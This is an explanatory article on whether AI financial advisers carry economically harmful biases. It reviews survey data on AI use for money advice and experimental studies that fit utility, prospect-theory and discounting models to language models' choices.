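# Harmful biases in AI financial advisers, and whether models must be free of them before they advise

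## What makes an adviser's bias economically harmful

An AI adviser is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that recommends a financial choice but leaves the decision to a person. For example, someone types in their age, salary and savings balance, asks how much of the savings to put into stocks, and gets back a number with reasons. This definition excludes programs that trade a customer's money on their own and chatbots that only explain what a bond is, though in practice a conversation often drifts from explanation into advice.

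Language models learn from text written by people, and people make systematic mistakes about money. A model may learn those mistakes and pass them on to the people it advises. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) ask that models which assist with economic decisions be "immune to economically harmful biases". Whether that requirement is sensible depends on what counts as a bias and what counts as harm, and neither is obvious.

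### How many people ask

Estimates of how many American adults use AI for financial guidance run from about one in seven to more than half, probably in large part because surveys word the question differently. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that Gallup, working with the investment firm Edward Jones, found in 2026 that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for some of it. Only three quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so the share of all adults is about 13 or 14%. The headline of Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) rounds the 18% up and omits that it covers only people who sought guidance. A February survey of 2,504 American adults, conducted by the research firm Big Village for TD Bank (2026), asked whether people use AI to aid their financial management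 decisions, and 55% said they do.

TD Bank also reported that the figure had been 10% a year earlier, and others have repeated the claim. The two figures are hard to believe as a like-for-like comparison, because TD Bank (2025) announced that 61% of millennials were already using AI to manage their finances. If millennials made up about the same share of the sample in 2025 as in 2026, a little over a quarter, they alone would have brought the total to about 17%.

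British estimates show the same spread. Lloyds Banking Group found that 56% of adults had used AI to manage money in the past year, according to MoneyAge's *28 million adults using AI tools for managing money*. The research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 consumers in April 2026 for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, and found that 16% currently use AI for at least one personal finance task. *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), from the American online finance company SoFi, reports a higher figure for investors, with 75% using AI for decisions in October. OpenAI said in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for money matters, including budgeting.

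The Yonder survey, the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, is the most useful of these because it separates explanation from advice. Of the 16%, most use AI to summarise or simplify information, and 61% ask it to suggest what they should do. So roughly one British adult in ten uses AI as an adviser in the strict sense, about as many as the 9% who use traditional financial advice according to the FCA's *The Mills Review*. Among people who used AI when investing in shares or funds, 78% compared its advice with other information and 18% said they followed it. Younger investors may be less careful. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own or are considering investments, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based on the AI's output alone.

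### Error, noise and tilt

A factual error is a false statement about the world, such as a wrong tax threshold. In one set of tests the model Claude Haiku 4.5 misread a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost a user £17,500, and a model invented a rule under which student borrowers can stop repaying by moving abroad. (The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), gives both examples in its account of the tests.)

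Random variation is the spread in answers to the same question. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a user who asks twice can get two different numbers.

A bias is a tilt that remains when the scatter has averaged out. Suppose that the right equity share for some client, meaning the percentage of financial assets held in stocks, is 60%. The client puts the question to two chatbots, five times each. One answers 40, 75, 55, 70 and 60. The other answers 44, 46, 45, 43 and 47. The first chatbot averages exactly 60 and has no tilt, although a client who asked only once might walk away with 40. The second is admirably steady and about 15 points too low every time. In symbols:

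answer = right answer + tilt + noise

Asking an adviser the same question n times and averaging the answers makes the noise shrink in proportion to 1/√n if the answers are independent, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Across a million users, noise pushes some too far one way and some too far the other, while bias pushes them all in the same direction.

An AI adviser's answers can vary and still be biased, just as a loaded die still lands on different faces. A claim of bias requires evidence that the average answer stays skewed across repeats and across rewordings that shouldn't matter. Jared Moore, who studies the ethics of AI at Stanford, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that nobody can really call a model biased if its answers change when someone rephrases or translates the question. That seems a little too strict for money questions, but his caution does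 apply to a screenshot of one terrible answer, which is no evidence of a skewed average.

Errors can add up to a bias when most of them push people toward the same choice. For example, a model that gets a dozen pension rules wrong gives biased advice if the mistakes mostly encourage people to withdraw their money early. A model whose mistakes follow no such pattern is unreliable but not biased.

This matters for interpreting a much-repeated figure from September 2026, that chatbots get 57% of financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers and so has some commercial interest in general chatbots being unreliable. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects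 such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, and ran each question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers. The average pass rate, excluding one retired model, was 43%. It was 54% on general questions that needed no calculation and 12% on multi-part questions with interacting tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, passed 61% of the time. Some models failed 99% of the harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

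These numbers are bad, but the marking was strict. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list. If a hypothetical question had eight required items and a model got each right nine times in ten, independently, it would pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The recorded failures are consistent with this. Of these, 37.1% were answers that were incomplete in some general way, and another 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of failures, which would be three or four in every hundred answers.

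A failure rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes lean in one direction. It would be 57% whether every mistake cost the user money or half of them happened to save some. To find a bias in Saturn's answers, someone would have to sort the mistakes by their effect, such as too much risk or too little, and check whether the same tendency appears across the five repeats. Even a model that passed all 121 questions could be badly biased, because questions with an answer key don't test its advice on questions without one, such as "how much should I put in stocks?"

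Users can't easily notice such bias. Andrew Lo, the finance professor among the three who called for immunity, says that models deliver good and bad advice with "the same pleasant and convincing affect", as quoted by Woods (2026) in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*. A user can catch an error in a tax threshold by checking it, but bias shows up only across many answers, and most users see only one answer.

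### How economists score a choice

When a question has no correct answer, economists measure and compare choosers' preferences with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's score multiplied by its probability. For example, a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and $50 on tails pays $100 on average. If the score is the square root of the dollar amount, the toss has an expected utility of (12.25 + 7.07) / 2 = 9.66, while a sure $100 scores 10. A chooser with this utility function prefers the sure $100 to a gamble with the same average payoff, which is called **risk aversion**.

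The **certainty equivalent** of a gamble is the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. Here it is the sum whose square root is 9.66, about $93. Ross and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten chance of $50: someone who goes purely by averages values it at a sure $5, and a risk-averse person may value it at less. Economists often write the strength of risk aversion as γ (gamma) and use the formula

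u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

with the logarithm taking its place when γ is exactly 1. The square root corresponds to γ = ½. At γ = 0 the person cares only about the average, and the coin toss is worth its full $100. At γ = 2 it is worth $75, and at γ = 5 only about $59.

**Loss aversion** means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose a person is given $100 and then offered a coin toss that adds $50 or takes $50 away. The possible final sums are $150 and $50, as before. But a person who counts losses double values the toss at half of +$50 plus half of −$100, which is −$25, and turns it down. If the same toss were described as a prize of either $150 or $50, with no mention of a loss, that person would value it at $100. Risk aversion depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while loss aversion also depends on the starting point from which the person counts gains and losses,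 which a change of wording can move.

**Time discounting** means valuing money less the later it arrives. Ross and colleagues asked models, among other things, whether to take $920 now or $1,000 in a month. Taking the $920 means giving up a return of 8.7% in one month, which compounds to about 170% a year.

A **dominated option** pays less than another in every possible outcome. The original toss dominates an offer of $120 on heads and $40 on tails, and you can tell this without knowing anyone's γ.

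### Three tests of harm

Advice can be judged fairly only by what the adviser could have known at the time. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the services platform Pearl.com, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Lloyds, by contrast, credits AI with saving its users an average of £399 a year. Neither figure is strong evidence about bias, because good advice can turn out badly. For the chooser with the square-root formula, the coin toss is a better choice than a sure $85, yet half the people who rightly take it end up with $50.

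The strongest criticism of financial advice is that it is dominated, meaning that another available option would leave the client better off in every outcome. Suppose two funds track the same index in the same way, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.80%. On $10,000, the annual fees are about $5 and $80. The more expensive fund ends up behind whatever the market does, so an AI adviser that keeps recommending it harms every client who prefers more money to less. This test requires knowing almost nothing about the user beyond that preference and the fact that both options were open. However, it settles few cases, because most real financial choices trade one good thing against another. Even apparent cases of dominance need some care. Keeping $5,000 in a savings account at 2% while owing $5,000 on a credit card at 22% costs $1,000 a year, but a customer may have good reason to hold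 the cash, because the card issuer can cut their credit limit in the same month that they lose their job.

The next kind of bias is advice that departs from what the user's goals call for. Suppose an AI adviser tells everyone to take a sure $70 instead of the coin toss. The client with γ = 0 loses the equivalent of $30, because the toss was worth $100 to that client. The client with γ = 2 loses $5, and the client with γ = 5 gains about $11. Whether cautious retirement advice helps or hurts a given saver depends on the same calculation with larger sums.

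Applying this goals test requires knowing the client's risk aversion, how long the money has to last, what it is for, and how much the client minds waiting. It also requires a theory that turns those goals into a recommended choice. For saving and retirement, this is usually life-cycle theory, the economic theory of how to save, spend and invest over a whole life. Each of these inputs is open to dispute. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* summarises work by Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor, who found that AI advice would move people closer to the patterns that standard economic models recommend, but that it has retirees draw down their savings too little. That is a loss for a retiree who wants to spend the money on travel, but it may suit one who wants to leave it to a daughter.

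The weakest test is whether the advice leaves out facts about the client that it ought to use. An evaluator changes one fact, keeps the rest of the conversation the same, and sees whether the recommendation changes. If a client mentions having just lost a job and the suggested monthly spending stays the same, the evaluator can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the right amount. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes such a failure in Choukhmane's research, which found that the advice often does not adjust properly to shocks like unemployment.

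Applying this missing-facts test requires knowing which facts the client gave and judging whether they matter. A lost job clearly matters, but it is harder to tell whether a remark about disliking banks does. The test exposes a fault in how the adviser reaches its recommendation, though the recommendation may still be right by luck. For example, a chatbot that suggests 60% in stocks to everyone gives suitable advice to clients who should hold 60%. The test is therefore a much better guide to harm across a population than to any one person's loss.

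### Departing from the textbook

None of these tests depends on whether the adviser behaves like *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Researchers often compare models with that agent, and the comparison is informative, but differing from it isn't in itself harmful.

Part of the trouble is that rational agents can differ in their risk aversion, γ. Ross and colleagues say that a rational agent might value a one-in-ten chance of $50 at exactly $5, which describes someone with γ = 0. Expected utility theory allows any γ, and a person with γ = 5 can be just as consistent as a person with γ = 0. Suppose a homeowner has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing a $200,000 house. The average loss is $1,000 a year, and an insurer charges $1,200 to cover it. The γ = 0 agent declines because the policy loses $200 a year on average, but most homeowners would be wise to buy it.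 An AI adviser with its risk aversion removed would talk them out of it, harming them by their own goals while scoring perfectly on the benchmark. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as harmful may depend on context, and that some goals, such as retirement, can call for more risk aversion.

The right level of patience is also hard to define. Ross and colleagues note that there is no universally agreed rational rate of time discounting, because the rate depends on things like interest rates. Turning down 8.7% a month looks foolish for someone with money in the bank, but taking the $920 may well be the right choice for a tenant who faces eviction on Friday.

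Loss aversion is harder to judge. Suppose an adviser recommends the toss when it is described as "$150 or $50" but rejects it when it is described as "$50 up or $50 down". If the client's goals haven't changed, at least one of those answers is wrong, unless taking and refusing the toss are equally good. Such a flip is therefore evidence of harm even when nobody knows the client's γ. But some clients do suffer more from a loss than they enjoy a gain, and some of them will sell everything in a panic after a bad month. Consistently recommending a less volatile portfolio might serve such a client better than recommending the one the textbook agent would hold.

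## The 2024 experiments behind the demand for immunity

The demand for immunity comes at the end of an August 2024 paper whose experiments are mostly about games, not advice. Ross and colleagues took three games that economists have long used to measure people's preferences, gave them in writing to nine language models, and worked out which utility function best fit the answers. The models are now several generations old, so the paper's numbers are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

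### From a game to a utility function

The model received each game as text. Standing instructions gave the rules and a strict answer format, and a second message posed one turn of the game, such as "You have 10 dollars. How much do you offer?" Ross and colleagues asked every question 100 times and kept the full distribution of answers.

The models then took a competence test for each game, and only the models that passed went on to the fitting. If a player can't work out that giving away $4 of $10 leaves $6, an offer of $4 is not evidence of that player's generosity.

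Fitting means adjusting a few numbers in a formula, called parameters, until the formula's predictions come as close as possible to the actual choices. Ross and colleagues then compared each model's parameters with those that economists had estimated for people in classic studies of the 1990s, and with those of a perfectly rational agent.

| Model | Splitting a pot | Gambles | Waiting for money |
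|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | passed | passed | passed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | passed | passed | passed |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | passed | failed | passed |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | passed | failed | failed |
| Claude 2.1 | passed | failed | failed |
| Llama 2 13B | passed | failed | failed |
| Llama 2 7B | failed | failed | failed |
| Llama 2 70B | failed | failed | failed |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | failed | failed | failed |

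Models passed 11 of the 27 tests, so the paper's results on gambling all come from two models by one developer, and its results on patience come from three models. The Llama and Mistral models also ran in a compressed form, with their internal numbers rounded to 4 bits, which may have made them somewhat less competent.

### Splitting a pot

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would take any positive offer, but people often turn down small ones. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this with a utility function that subtracts something for inequality in either direction:

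U = own payoff − envy × (how far the other player is ahead) − guilt × (how far one is ahead oneself)

If the pot is $10 and the offer is $3, the proposer would keep $7, which is $4 more than the responder would get. Accepting therefore scores 3 − 4 × envy for the responder, and rejecting scores 0. A responder whose envy parameter is above 0.75 rejects.

The six models that passed offered about half the pot on average, from 46% for GPT-4 to 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. As responders, they generally accepted lower offers than people do, except for Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. Ross and colleagues concluded that the models had less envy and more guilt than people.

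The guilt figures are open to some doubt. The paper calculates guilt as one minus the share offered, which gives GPT-4 a guilt parameter of 0.54 but would give the highest possible value, 1, to a proposer who offered nothing. A generous offer may also have nothing to do with guilt, since a selfish proposer who fears rejection will offer a decent share too. Of the three games, this one matters least for an AI adviser, because savers rarely have to split their money with a stranger.

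### Gambles

The second game measures attitudes to risk and loss. The prompt presents a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the model accepts or rejects each sure amount in place of the gamble. The point at which it switches gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal in value to the gamble. One of the 56 gambles was a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, against sure losses that ran from $50 to $100. The prompt also stated the gamble's expected value, −$95. Users who describe a risky choice to a chatbot rarely state its expected value, so a model's choices might follow expected value more closely here than they would in conversation.

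Ross and colleagues fitted the answers with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people handle risk. It has two parts. A value function scores an amount won or lost:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^β for losses

A weighting function converts each probability p into the weight it carries in the decision:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1−p)^φ)^(1/φ)

The value of a prospect is v(x) × w(p). An α below 1 means risk aversion over gains, and it corresponds to 1 − γ in the utility function of the previous section. A β below 1 means a willingness to gamble to avoid a sure loss. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. When φ is below 1, small probabilities are overweighted and large ones underweighted. At φ = 0.8, a 10% chance carries a weight of about 14% and a 90% chance about 84%.

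Kahneman and Tversky put α and β at about 0.88 for people, and λ at about 2.25. Ignoring probability weights, someone with those parameters would need a possible win of about $250 to accept a coin toss that could lose $100. With λ = 1 and the same α and β, $100 would be enough.

The competence test required a model to switch only once between the gamble and the sure amount, since a chooser who accepts a sure $60, rejects $70 and accepts $80 has no certainty equivalent. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. With gains, both weighted probabilities correctly and were less risk averse than people. With losses, GPT-4 avoided risk. GPT-4 Turbo sought it, as people do, but distorted probabilities more than they do and sometimes made choices that contradicted the strategy it had just stated.

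According to the paper's summary, models show weaker loss aversion than people. But three months earlier, *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings* (Ross, 2024), a thesis from the same project, had reported stronger loss aversion. So few models passed the test that a modest change in the data or the fitting could perhaps reverse the result, and even if it holds, it is weak support for a general claim.

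### Waiting for money

The third game offers $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years, or a smaller sum now. Ross and colleagues varied the smaller sum to find where the model switched, over 217 combinations, and fitted the hyperbolic discounting formula

value now = x / (1 + kd)

where x is the sum, d the delay and k the discount rate. A higher k means less patience.

To pass, a model had to value money less the later it came and prefer some money to none. Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llamas) failed by choosing $0 now over a positive sum later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted the future more steeply than people do. The formula accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the two GPT-4 models' answers, but only 57% in Gemini's. Goli and Singh (2023) had already found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people.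 In their tests, GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward no matter how much larger the later one was.

To see what such impatience could do to a saver, take k = 0.2 a year, an illustrative value. Compare what $1,000 in the future is worth today by that formula with what it costs to provide at a market interest rate of 5%:

| $1,000 arrives in | Value now at k = 0.2 | Cost now at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
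| 1 year | $833 | $952 |
| 30 years | $143 | $231 |

A client can turn $231 today into $1,000 in thirty years. An AI adviser that applied k = 0.2 would value that $1,000 at $143 today and tell the client to spend the $231. The same adviser would reject any one-year saving plan that paid less than 20%. That includes every ordinary savings account, so it could not give the usual advice to build up an emergency fund. Over thirty years, the return it requires falls to 6.7% a year. It might therefore approve of a retirement fund expected to earn 7% while advising the same client against keeping cash for emergencies such as a broken boiler.

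Hyperbolic discounting also leads the adviser to reverse its recommendations. Suppose the client can have $850 in thirty years or $1,000 in thirty-one. Today those are worth $121 and $139 at k = 0.2, so the adviser recommends waiting for the $1,000. After thirty years, the $850 is available at once and the $1,000, still a year away, is worth $833, so the adviser recommends the $850. As with the reworded coin toss, one of those answers is wrong unless the client's goals have changed.

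All this assumes that a model would use the same discount rate for a client as it does when choosing for itself. The waiting game didn't test that, because its prompt only gave the model two options and told it to choose.

### Trying to change GPT-4 with prompts

Ross and colleagues did look at advice in a smaller set of trials with GPT-4, using the gambles and ten answers per question. They first tested whether instructions could change the model's attitude to risk, since someone giving financial advice may want that attitude to be closer to the textbook agent's.

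Plain instructions worked badly. Telling GPT-4 to be risk averse or loss averse shifted its choices over gains only slightly. Over losses, telling it not to be risk averse should have made it readier to gamble, but its fitted curve bent the other way. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no substantial difference. Showing GPT-4 one worked example of a risk-averse or loss-averse choice moved its choices in the intended direction. With two examples, one of a gain and one of a loss, it mixed them up and the effect weakened or disappeared.

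GPT-4 then either played a teenager, a middle-aged person and a senior citizen, or advised each of them. Playing the teenager or the senior citizen made it less loss averse but didn't change its risk aversion. When advising, it suggested that senior citizens be less loss averse than the two younger groups. This may reflect a guess about what older people want, because the prompt told GPT-4 to advise each group according to its preferences. The advice otherwise seems odd, since older people usually have less time to earn back a loss. Either way, the attitude to loss that GPT-4 showed when playing a role didn't carry over to its advice.

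### The immunity sentence

The demand that models be "immune to economically harmful biases" takes up half a sentence in the paper's discussion. It is a judgment about what standard to set, so no experiment could establish it, and the paper includes no test for immunity.

Ross and colleagues say their results make it difficult to generalise about the biases of language models as a class, because a model can be competent in one setting and not in another. Claude 2.1, for instance, could play the ultimatum game but not the gambles. They claim only to identify specific biases in specific versions. The caveat about context and goals such as retirement is a second qualification. With both qualifications, the demand applies to a particular version, a particular kind of decision and a particular user, which is much narrower than the quotation alone suggests.

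Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised the original experiments, which are among the most discussed in economics. They changed the wording and added the competence tests to guard against this, but they can't rule it out. The worry was reasonable. When Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked newer models to justify how they had split a pot, Microsoft's Phi 4's answer cited "insights in game theory" about which offers people commonly accept. Such an answer shows familiarity with the literature and may not be evidence of a preference.

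Laboratory games are also a doubtful guide to behaviour elsewhere, as economists have long found with people. Using them on models further assumes that a model would do what it says it would do. Ross and colleagues varied the layout of the answers and the order and labels of the options, and most strategies held. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's offers changed significantly with the layout, and reordering the options shifted the answers of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B in the waiting game slightly. They acknowledge that many other wordings remain untried.

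### Newer models and gambles

Later studies mostly support the August 2024 paper's finding that models are less loss-averse than people. In the closest replication, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) presented 56 gambles to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, 100 times each. For gains, the model valued gambles at almost exactly their average payoff (α = 1.06, φ = 1.00), and its loss aversion (λ) was 1.54. Giving the player a name in the prompt, either Joseph or Kelly, should not have affected loss aversion, but λ fell to 0.80 for both names, so losses counted for less than gains. The formula fitted those answers less well, so 0.80 may be imprecise.

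*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on gambles of £0.20 to £12. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and three others took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it paid less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 83.5% of the favourable gambles, and Llama 4 Maverick took only 32%. When the averages were equal, most models took the sure sum.

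Choosing by average payoff is sensible at these stakes. Someone with £50,000 and a γ of 2 would pay less than a third of a penny to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses them £12. The homeowner deciding whether to insure a house faces a far larger risk relative to their wealth, and these gambles can't show whether a model that rightly goes by averages at £12 would choose more cautiously when the stakes are that high.

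The findings aren't entirely consistent. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models were especially sensitive to negative outcomes. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found some models more sensitive to losses, others more sensitive to gains, and some whose choices prospect theory couldn't describe at all.

Part of the disagreement may come from how prospect theory is fitted to the choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people and fitted two versions of the theory. One version gave the people a risk parameter of 0.04, which is extremely risk averse, while the other gave 0.87, close to the neutral value of 1. Both versions fitted about equally well. When every outcome is a loss, the formula can't separate a stronger dislike of losses from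 less random choice. Comparisons between a model's λ and the human 2.25, including those in the 2024 paper, therefore need a good deal of caution.

The raw choices in the same study are more informative. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like an agent who cares only about average payoffs. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 often changed their choice when the two options swapped places, and did so more than people did. They also reacted more than people when gains became losses of the same size, though a consistently cautious chooser could fail that test too. The order of the options is irrelevant to any client's goals, so sensitivity to it is a fault whatever the client's γ. Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human departures from textbook theory, so the size of the gap may not carry over to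 ordinary financial choices.

### Newer models and patience

Of the 2024 findings, the one on time is the most out of date. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) had 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The yearly interest rate that best explained each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9%. At the lowest and highest rates, $1,000 due in five years is worth about $830 and $580 today, respectively. Some clients would want more patience than the 11.4% rate implies, but at these rates none of the models would take $920 now over $1,000 in a month.

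Fish and colleagues also improved on the 2024 competence test, which they thought measured a model's consistency more than its ability. They told each of 15 models which interest rate the user wanted it to apply and counted how often it chose correctly. The models scored between 94% and 100%. Adding a user's name to the prompt made no significant difference to the implied rates in tests of 36 names on six models.

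In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse of the 2024 comparison. On a standard 27-item questionnaire, models discounted the future three to eight times less than people, whose discount rate (k) was about 0.013 per day. A model can be far more patient than the average respondent and still be too impatient to give good advice on saving, because even a small daily rate adds up over a month. At the human rate, $100 in a month is worth $72 today. At the models' rates, it is worth between about $89 and $95, so even the most patient models give up around 5% to avoid a month's wait.

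The same study gave models a task closer to advice. They chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The money was useful only if it arrived by a deadline one to five years away, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly depending on which option was listed first. The leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, although the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

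Other results are less consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models small sums, up to about $85, and found that most of them, including several reasoning models, didn't follow the expected pattern of requiring a larger reward for a longer wait. Fish and colleagues asked for reasons and had the model choose for a user, which might explain some of the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's discounting closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and that the curve fitted larger models better. If models discount this way, their advice could still reverse as a date approaches, even when the overall rate is reasonable. In the Fish study, however, a single constant rate explained nearly all of GPT-5's choices from one month to five years.

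### Newer models, instructions and advice

Instructions still change behaviour unevenly. In an auction experiment, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that telling models to seek risk raised the minimum prices they set as sellers, while telling them to avoid risk changed almost nothing, presumably because they were already cautious. In the ultimatum game, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned models greedy or selfless beliefs. A greedy proposer was supposed to keep at least 70% of the pot, but GPT-5.2 kept only 47 to 48% when both players were greedy. Claude Opus 4.8 went further than its selfless role required, keeping nothing in several conditions where it could have kept up to 30%. An AI adviser told that its client is "moderately cautious" may likewise adjust its advice too little or too much.

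Cook and colleagues also found the gap that Ross and colleagues saw between playing a role and giving advice, and theirs was larger. They used the dictator game, in which the second player can't punish a mean offer, so the first player needn't share to avoid rejection. Most of the open models they tested gave away close to half when they played, and their fitted dislike of inequality was generally stronger than people's. But when advising the first player, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% of the pot, compared with the 44% or so it gave when playing that role itself. Llama 4 Scout showed almost the same difference. Other models changed little between roles. OLMo 2 favoured an even split in both, and Gemma 3 gave nothing in either.

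Mistral's advice to a client who wants to keep the money is better than its own play would suggest, but it would serve a client who wanted to be fair less well. An evaluator could not have predicted the advice in either case from how the model played, and the three 2024 games measured play almost exclusively.

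## Why a bias is hard to state for a whole model family

People know AI advisers by the names of model families, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. A family includes all the models its developer releases under that name, in several versions and sizes. Even a single version is hard to sum up, since Claude 2.1 passed one of the 2024 competence tests and failed another. A bias describes a whole family only if it holds across versions, sizes and tasks, and often it doesn't.

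### Twelve models and sixteen questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared three models each from the GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Llama (Meta) families. They chose a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each family, which for Claude were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. The latest draft dates from January 2026, but all twelve models came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results are for models that few people still use.

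Every model answered each of sixteen questions from classic psychology experiments 100 times. Six concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and waiting, and ten concern beliefs, such as how likely something is given the evidence. Bini and colleagues classed an answer as rational if it matched the answer a textbook rational agent would give, human-like if it was the mistake most people make, and neither otherwise.

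One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, the chooser has just received $1,000 and picks between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the chooser has just received $2,000 and picks between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure $500 in the first part and gamble in the second.

| | The sure option leaves | The gamble leaves |
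|---|---|---|
| First part | $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000 |
| Second part | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

The two parts offer the same final sums, so choosing the sure option in one and the gamble in the other is the same kind of contradiction as with the reworded coin toss.

The scoring of this question is a little harsh because it counts answers as "rational" only if they are both consistent and risk-averse. Both options average $1,500, so a risk-neutral chooser (γ = 0) is indifferent between them and can answer as most people do without being inconsistent. Bini and colleagues also class gambling both times as "neither", although a person who enjoys risk could consistently do so.

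### Preferences and beliefs moved in opposite directions

The more advanced models made more of the human mistakes on questions about preferences, but fewer on questions about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

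Across the four families, the newer large models were about 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to answer a preference question rationally, but about 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Large models differed from small ones of the same generation in the same directions, by 33 points on preference questions and 24 on belief questions. A general claim that newer models were less biased would therefore have been true only for beliefs.

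The large recent models also differed from one another. This table gives each model's most common type of answer to the six preference questions, with its share of the 100 answers.

| Bias tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal between gains and losses (the pair above) | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | rational, 100% |
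| Loss aversion | rational, 100% | human-like, 66% | human-like, 88% | rational, 100% |
| Misweighting of probabilities | rational, 92% | neither, 100% | neither, 100% | neither, 72% |
| Judging a choice in isolation from one's other money | human-like, 81% | neither, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% |
| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% |
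| Hyperbolic discounting | rational, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 100% | human-like, 93% |

Only the dislike of unknown odds appeared in all four. The table also shows that most models gave nearly the same answer every time, so repeating each question a hundred times added little. The whole trend in preferences depends on six questions, and one or two unusual ones could account for a good part of it.

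Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Models are trained partly on human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly, and this may make their preferences more human. More data and computing power may help larger models work out statistical facts, which would improve their beliefs. Memorisation is another possible explanation, at least for the belief scores, as it was for the 2024 games.

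### Forecasts, charts and instructions

The models could not have memorized the answers to one forecasting task, because Bini and colleagues simulated new data for it. The six models that could read charts saw 40 values of a random series and predicted the next ones. Each value in a series is a fraction ρ of the previous value plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.6 predicts 30, much as an investor might expect most of a fund's lucky year to repeat. People tend to overestimate ρ, and so did the three smaller models, while the three large ones came close to the true value.

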